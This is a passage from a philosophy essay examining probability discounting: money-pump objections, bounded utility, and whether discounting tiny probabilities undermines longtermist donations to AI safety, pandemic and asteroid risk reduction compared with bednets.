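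Kosonen says this answer doesn't help against her pumps. It would help a discounter who expected to face the same pump many times. In 100 rounds, someone who always swapped would have about a 53% chance of winning $1,000 at least once. A discounter who judged all the rounds together would count that chance and want to swap, so she would have no reason to pay. But the exploiter needs only one round, and a single round has no similar choices to add to it. She could still judge the two offers within that round as a single choice, but that would again require resolute choice, because she would have to stick to the plan she chose.

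### Cibinel's dilemma

Pietro Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't free discounters from the choice between fanatical verdicts and circular preferences. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends discounting against Kosonen and others but accepts that both problems arise and gives an example of each.

Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. A tail discounter saves the 1,000. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will come about whatever she does. If her threshold is below 1%, she no longer ignores that outcome. The research slightly raises its probability, so she funds the research, even though it is as unlikely as before to achieve anything.

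She could avoid this by applying her threshold to the difference her choice makes. Barrett is most attracted to this version, under which the discounter would save the 1,000 lives in both cases. But it makes her preferences circular. Suppose she ignores any change in probability of 5 percentage points or less, and is certain to get $1 million. She would accept a 95% chance of the million in return for a sure $50, and then a 90% chance for another $50. Returning to certainty would now raise her chance by 10 points, which is above her threshold, so she would give up the $100 and pay a fee to do it. A lower threshold doesn't prevent this, because the exploiter can use a larger prize.

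Tarsney shows that the trouble is more general. Imagine a machine that will draw a number from 1 to 100 and pay the agent $1,000 whichever number comes up. She can add $1 to the payoff for every number if she takes $100 off the payoff for one of them. If she ignores a 1% chance of loss, she accepts this deal, then the same deal for a second number, and so on. After 100 deals, each payoff has gone up by $100 and down by $100, and she has exactly what she started with. Tarsney proves that, given some very weak assumptions, preferences become circular on any view on which a large enough sure improvement always outweighs a small enough shift in probability. So whatever procedure the discounter uses, she has to accept circular preferences or give weight to some tiny shifts in probability.

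### Do the alternatives do better?

Barrett concedes that discounters are open to money pumps, but he argues that fanatics are open to worse ones. He relies on a pump from *Infinite Prospects* by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs (2021). Suppose an agent values money without limit and has a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. An exploiter offers to exchange it for a ticket that pays $1 more at every length of the game but depends on a different coin. The new ticket is better, so she pays a few cents to switch. The exploiter then tosses the second coin and shows her what she has won. Whatever the amount, it is finite, and she values her old ticket above any finite sum, so she will pay as much as he asks to get it back.

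This agent satisfies ordinary Independence but violates a version of it for infinitely many outcomes. The new ticket is a lottery over its possible payoffs, and she prefers the old ticket to each of them. The infinite version therefore implies that replacing every payoff with the old ticket would give her something better than the new ticket. But it would just give her the old ticket, which she considers worse than the new one.

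Gustafsson argues that expected utility maximisers who use foresight can't be exploited even by an infinite series of offers. But Tarsney gives a money pump for agents who look ahead that needs only two choices and a gamble with infinitely many possible payoffs. In dollar terms, the agent chooses between a St. Petersburg ticket with a $1 bonus and one with a $2 bonus on the same coin. If she takes the $2 bonus, she can swap her winnings, after seeing them, for a fresh ticket with no bonus. She knows she would always swap, so she takes the $1 bonus, although the other ticket would have paid more however the coin fell.

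A discounter avoids these losses because she puts a finite price on each ticket. Barrett concludes that money pumps favour discounters, or at least leave the two sides even. I doubt the size of the fanatic's loss matters much, since on Gustafsson's view even a tiny sure loss shows that an agent is irrational. It seems more important that the fanatic faces such losses only when there are infinitely many possible payoffs. Tarsney thinks her best defence is that we can't expect rationality to protect an agent from every such loss in these cases, though he is not persuaded by it. The discounter has no similar defence, because she loses her dollar in a case with one draw and one coin toss.

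The fanatic's vulnerability to money pumps can't make the discounter's preferences rational. It would weaken Kosonen's argument more if every view were vulnerable, but expected utility maximisers with bounded utility avoid both kinds of pump. For them, every ticket has at least one possible prize worth as much as the ticket itself.

Bounded utility has other problems. Barrett imagines that the world almost certainly contains 10¹⁰ happy people, with a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that it contains only you. If the value of 10¹⁰ lives is close enough to the bound, bounded utility implies that it is better to add one life in the unlikely small world than 10⁶⁰ lives in the almost certain large one.

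Kosonen objects that bounded utility conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects. Suppose a million strangers are in danger, and saving any number of them is worth at most 1,000 times as much as saving one. We can save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 2 in 1,000,000 chance of saving them all. The gamble doubles each person's chance of being saved, so it is better according to ex ante Pareto. But its expected utility is at most 0.002 times that of saving one person, so bounded utility favours saving one.

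Tarsney does not find this kind of conflict decisive. He imagines that humanity must flee a doomed Earth and can build only one of two starships. The two are equally likely to work, but the first works only if the universe is full of other civilisations, and the second only if we are almost certainly alone. The choice makes no difference to any individual's chances. He thinks preferring the second is still reasonable, even at some sacrifice, because it makes an empty universe less likely.

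## A $10,000 donation and the case for longtermism

Someone might accept the drawbacks of discounting because it seems to offer a way to avoid longtermism. Longtermists, in Kosonen's sense, hold that in the most important decisions, the expected value of our acts depends mainly on their effects in the far future. They usually argue for this by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number. If 100 trillion people are still to be born, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much, in expectation, as saving a million lives.

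This looks a lot like the mugger's arithmetic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The brewery that makes the stranger's favourite ale is developing a vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. A discounter can refuse because the probability of saving humanity this way is tiny. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that she can't refuse longtermist charities for the same reason.

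### Shivani's options

Kosonen borrows a donor called Shivani from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism. Shivani has $10,000. If a life costs a little over $4,000 to save, she can save about 2.5 lives by paying for bednets through the Against Malaria Foundation. Or she can try to lower the risk of extinction over the next 100 years. Kosonen's inputs, which date from 2017 to 2021, give her three ways to do this:

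- **AI safety.** The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 1 in 1,000, and $1 billion of spending would cut it by 1%. Shivani's share of the $1 billion lowers the chance by 1 in 10 billion.
- **Pandemics.** The chance of extinction is 1 in 22,000, and $250 billion spent on health systems would cut it by 1%. Shivani lowers it by about 1 in 50 trillion.
- **Asteroids.** The chance of extinction is 1 in 15 billion. Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost $1.2 billion and cut the risk by 5%. Shivani lowers it by about 1 in 33,000 trillion.

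Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion excludes only the asteroid donation, while Buffon's 1 in 10,000 excludes all three. But these comparisons use the probabilities that Shivani makes a difference. Some discounters care only about the probabilities of the catastrophes themselves, which are much higher.

### Are the risks too small to count?

The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. This includes extinction and anything else that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. He gave 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. The astronomer Martin Rees thought our civilisation had no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Even the 1 in 1,000 used for Shivani's AI donation is ten times Buffon's threshold. The figure used for her pandemic donation falls below Buffon's threshold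 but above Condorcet's, and the asteroid figure falls below both.

A naive discounter could still ignore an AI catastrophe by listing it separately for every hour in which it might happen. Treating equally good outcomes as one doesn't prevent this, because an extra day of civilisation has some value, so extinction on Tuesday and extinction on Wednesday are not equally good. She could ignore extinction this way even if it were nearly certain, which Kosonen rightly calls absurd.

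A tail discounter counts extinction even when it is improbable, as long as both better and worse futures are likely enough. Suppose her threshold is 1 in 10,000, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that the future will contain so much human or animal suffering that extinction would be better. The worst ten-thousandth of her prospect then lies entirely within that 5%. Extinction is far from either end of her ranking of outcomes, so she counts all of its 1 in 22,000 probability. She also counts any change to that probability, however small, so the asteroid donation has some value for her.

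A discounter may feel that this misses the point of discounting. She could instead apply her threshold to the difference her act makes, as Barrett prefers. She would then ignore her tiny chance of saving humanity, but her objection would have changed to being about her small influence on the risks rather than the size of the risks themselves.

### Is the future too small?

The largest estimates of how many people will ever live assume that we settle space or create digital minds. A tail discounter might have to ignore such futures as improbable best cases. Kosonen therefore calculates how many future lives there must be for each donation to add more than 2.5 lives in expectation. She converts this number into years by assuming a constant population of 11 billion and a lifespan of 80 years, which gives 137.5 million new lives a year.

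| Donation | Expected future lives needed | Expected human lifespan needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemics | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroids | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

If natural causes were the only threat, humanity could expect to last at least another 87,000 years, which is enough for the AI donation but not for the others. A million years, roughly the average for a hominin species, is also enough for the pandemic donation. For the asteroid donation, humanity would have to survive for most of the roughly one billion years that the Earth will stay habitable.

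With a constant 0.377% risk of extinction each year, humanity's expected lifespan is 1/0.00377, or 265 years. This includes the next century, which Kosonen doesn't count as the far future. Of the 265 expected years, 182 fall after the first hundred, and they contain 25 billion lives. Almost none of this depends on improbably long futures, because the next 2,000 years account for 264 of the 265.

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk per century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year. If that risk never changed, the expected number of people living after the next century would be about 63 billion, and Shivani's AI donation would add about six lives in expectation.

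### Thorstad's challenge

Six lives is more than 2.5, but it is hardly astronomical. David Thorstad explains why in *High risk, low reward*. He starts from a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. If we get through this century, the expected value of this century and everything after it is v/r. An act that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises our chance of getting through it by f × r, so the act is worth

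f × r × v/r = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk makes protection more urgent but also leaves a shorter future to protect. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

Shivani's donation cuts the risk by a fixed amount rather than a fixed fraction, so it does less good when the background risk is higher. If humanity had a 50% chance of going extinct each century, the AI donation would add only about one far-future life, and the bednets would do more good.

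Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century if the value of each century grows linearly, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century if value doesn't grow. He thinks longtermists' best hope is the "time of perils" hypothesis, though he finds it poorly supported. On this hypothesis, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

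Longtermists don't have to be confident in lasting safety, though. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the future keeps its enormous expected value unless we are almost certain that the risk will never fall close to zero. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough. Discounters can't easily dismiss this, since 1% is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. A 1% chance that humanity lasts another million years adds 1.4 trillion expected lives, which makes the AI donation worth about 140 expected lives. To use Thorstad's result against longtermism, a discounter would have to put the chance of lasting safety below her threshold, which is a much stronger claim than that the hypothesis is poorly supported.

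Thorstad also attacks a stronger claim than Kosonen's. He denies that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but her argument requires only that the far-future effects of Shivani's best donation outweigh the good the bednets would do.

### Do newer figures change the result?

The cost of saving a life has barely changed. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) describes a $276 million bednet grant that the charity evaluator expects to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. For one campaign in the same country, GiveWell estimates $3,700 per life. At these rates, Shivani's $10,000 still saves between 2.4 and 2.7 lives.

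Most estimates of AI risk are well above 1 in 1,000, a figure Kosonen chose to be conservative. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of something like human extinction was 5%, or 10% on one wording of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for one of the questions, which suggests that a minority of researchers were far more worried than the rest. In September 2026, a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy).

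If the risk over the next century is 5%, and $1 billion still cuts that risk by 1%, Shivani's $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 200 million. She needs only 500 million future lives, less than four years' worth. If the risk is 0.01%, her donation lowers it by 1 in 100 billion, and she needs 250 billion lives, or about 1,800 years' worth. In both cases, her chance of making a difference is above Monton's threshold and far below Buffon's.

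Oddly, the 5% figure implies that Shivani should prefer AI safety to bednets even if she ignores the far future, because a 1 in 200 million cut in the risk would save, in expectation, 40 of the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Longtermism could still be true, because most of the donation's expected value would lie in the far future, but her choice would no longer depend on whether it is.

The least certain input is probably the assumption that $1 billion cuts the risk by 1%, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the money were a hundredth as effective, the AI donation would need 2.5 trillion future lives, or about 18,000 years' worth, at Kosonen's original risk of 1 in 1,000.

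### One donor's chance of making a difference

In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls the objection from making no difference the strongest of the three. State Discounting supports it in a natural way. Shivani divides the possibilities into three states:

- An AI catastrophe happens whatever she does (about 1 in 1,000).
- It happens unless she donates (1 in 10 billion).
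- It doesn't happen whatever she does (almost 999 in 1,000).

If she uses Buffon's threshold, she ignores the middle state. Donating to AI safety then looks no better than doing nothing, while bednets save two or three people, so she buys bednets.

She needs a reason to divide the possibilities like this, because an AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and if she lists them separately, the probability of every state might fall below her threshold. The least arbitrary method is to group states by how good their outcomes are, but Kosonen shows that this violates statewise dominance.

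Suppose humanity has a billion years left on Earth, and either of two space programmes might extend that at the same small cost. The table shows how many billions of years humanity would last. The discounter's threshold is just above 2%, and she compares each programme with doing nothing.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3% | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| Programme 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
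| Programme 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

She ignores Programme 1's 2% chance of giving humanity five billion years, so after rescaling, the programme is worth about 1.03 to her. With Programme 2, she ignores only the 1% chance of five billion years in event 3. Events 1 and 2 together give a 4% chance of two billion years, which she counts, so this programme is worth about 1.04. She chooses Programme 2, although Programme 1 does better in event 2 and just as well in every other event.

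She could compare the options directly with each other instead. If she compares them two at a time, she gets circular preferences. If she compares them all at once, an extra option for reducing a risk can lead her to do nothing about that risk. Suppose she ignores states with a probability below 2%, and the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%. One charity would lower the risk to 3%. Compared with bednets that save two lives, it makes the difference in a state with a probability of 2%, which she counts, so she donates to it. Then a second charity becomes available, which would lower the risk to 4% and also save one life. The 2% state splits into two states of 1% each, so she ignores both and buys the bednets.

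### The asteroid defences

Kosonen's more general argument applies however a discounter divides up states. In her example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and will almost certainly hit unless someone stops it. Many defence stations could fire at it, each at a small sacrifice. Each station has only a tiny chance of stopping it, but if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed.

Suppose there are 100,000 stations, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. But an operator with Buffon's threshold ignores her own 1 in 20,000 chance and counts only the cost of firing. If all the operators reason this way, none of them fires and the asteroid kills everyone.

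The operators are unselfish, want the same thing and follow the same theory, but by following it they bring about what they all consider the worst result. People often argue that a vote is worth casting, even though it will almost certainly not decide the election, because so much depends on the result if it does. The operators can't use this argument because discounters ignore that possibility. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining the case for voting, wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors.

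The operators could avoid the disaster by considering what they can achieve together, a requirement Kosonen calls Collective Difference-Making. But then Shivani should do the same. She and other donors could give $1 billion to AI safety and lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, a probability Kosonen considers too large to ignore. Discounters can therefore keep their objection to longtermism only by rejecting Collective Difference-Making, but then discounting gives disastrous advice and we have reason to reject it.

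Counting together doesn't oblige anyone to pay Pascal's mugger. Suppose he makes his offer to a billion people and they all pay. Either he has magic powers or he doesn't, so the chance that anyone receives the reward is still about 1 in 10 quadrillion. Each defence station, by contrast, adds its own independent chance of success, and each donation to AI safety pays for more work. But if enough muggers made promises that each had an independent chance of being true, people counting together would have to pay them.

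### What could a discounter reply?

The dilemma has a gap, because a discounter can count what everyone achieves together and still find that it falls below her threshold. The 1 in 100,000 figure for $1 billion of AI safety spending is above Condorcet's threshold but ten times smaller than Buffon's. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the figure becomes 1 in 2,000, which is above both thresholds, so the newer estimates matter more here than they did for Shivani alone. The other two causes stay below both thresholds. On Kosonen's figures, spending $250 billion on pandemics lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 2.2 million, and spending $1.2 billion on asteroids lowers it by 1 in 300 billion. Kosonen accepts that there may be some risks we can't affect even together, and that discounting might therefore change which risks longtermists should work on.

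A discounter could also reject counting together as unprincipled. The stations' combined chance of success belongs to a plan that no single operator can carry out, so someone who judges acts by their consequences seems to have no reason to care about it. Kosonen mentions several possible reasons, including that groups can have duties which their members share. Another comes from evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. One operator's decision to fire is evidence that others who think like her will fire too, but this reasoning only works when people are similar enough.

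Whatever the justification for counting people together, it is unclear whom to include. If an operator counts only people alive today, the same problem could arise across generations, with each one ignoring a small chance even though the chances add up over time. If she includes everyone everywhere, what she should do on Earth may depend on the choices people face in distant galaxies, and with enough people she might never ignore any chance, however small. Kosonen leaves these problems open because her dilemma doesn't require her to solve them. If counting together can't be defended, the discounter still has to explain why nobody should fire at the asteroid.

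She might say that individuals may ignore such chances but that a government should give the order to fire. This is a fair reply to the asteroid case, but it gives up much of the objection to longtermism. A government deciding whether to spend $1 billion on AI safety makes the whole difference, so it can't ignore the result on the grounds that its share is tiny.

Or she could lower her threshold until the trap disappears. If 8 billion people each used a threshold of about 1 in a trillion, the chances they ignored would add up to no more than about 1%. Shivani's pandemic and asteroid donations would still fall below it, but her 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe would be a hundred times above it.
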